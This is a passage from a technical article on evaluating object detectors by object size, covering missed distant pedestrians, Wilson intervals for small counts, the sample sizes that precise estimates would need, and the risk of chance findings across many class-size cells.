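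The pooled F1 of 0.76 does not reveal that the detector misses three quarters of the most distant pedestrians. The fifth column shows that 240 of those 900 misses have a box centred on the person, but it is too loose or badly placed to reach an IoU of 0.5. The other 660 have no such box above the threshold.

The table assigns false alarms to rows by the height of the false box, so an oversized box around a distant pedestrian can end up in the wrong row, as it can in COCO's bins. The table also covers only one threshold. Developers who haven't chosen a threshold could add free-response curves.

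#### Why the counts matter

Distant pedestrians and distant cyclists both have a recall of 0.25. The true recall for pedestrians is probably close to that, but for cyclists it could be 0.1 or 0.5, because the estimate comes from only 12 cyclists, of which the detector found 3.

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals. For *x* objects found out of *n*, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

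(*x* + *z*²/2 ± *z*√(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4)) / (*n* + *z*²)

The simpler textbook interval works poorly for small counts. If a detector finds none of 12 objects, the textbook interval for recall runs from 0 to 0, as if recall were certain to be zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 0.24.

Both formulas assume independent objects, so the intervals are too narrow if the same people appear in many frames. To address this, *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a mobile environmental survey robot, proposes counting each encounter with an object once, not once per frame, and interpreting results by object size only where there is enough independent evidence.

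#### The cost of more detail

Narrowing the interval for distant cyclists to about 5 points either way would take roughly 290 distant cyclists. At the rate in the sample report, finding that many would take 96,000 images instead of 4,000. Developers could instead search for images with distant cyclists, which takes less work and is suitable for measuring recall. They would still need ordinary images to measure false alarms, since the selected images may have unusual backgrounds.

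Reaching the same precision for each of COCO's 80 classes at each of three sizes would require about 69,000 objects, even if they were spread evenly over the 240 combinations of class and size. The validation images have only 36,781 labelled objects, and these are spread very unevenly.

More cells also mean more chance findings. Suppose a researcher compares two equally good detectors in 24 cells (eight classes at three sizes), with a 5% risk of a false finding in each. If the cells are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference. A strict correction would require a *p* below 0.002 in each cell, which would hide many real differences in the small cells. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by naming one or two important cells in advance, such as distant cyclists, and checking any unexpected differences in the other cells on new images.
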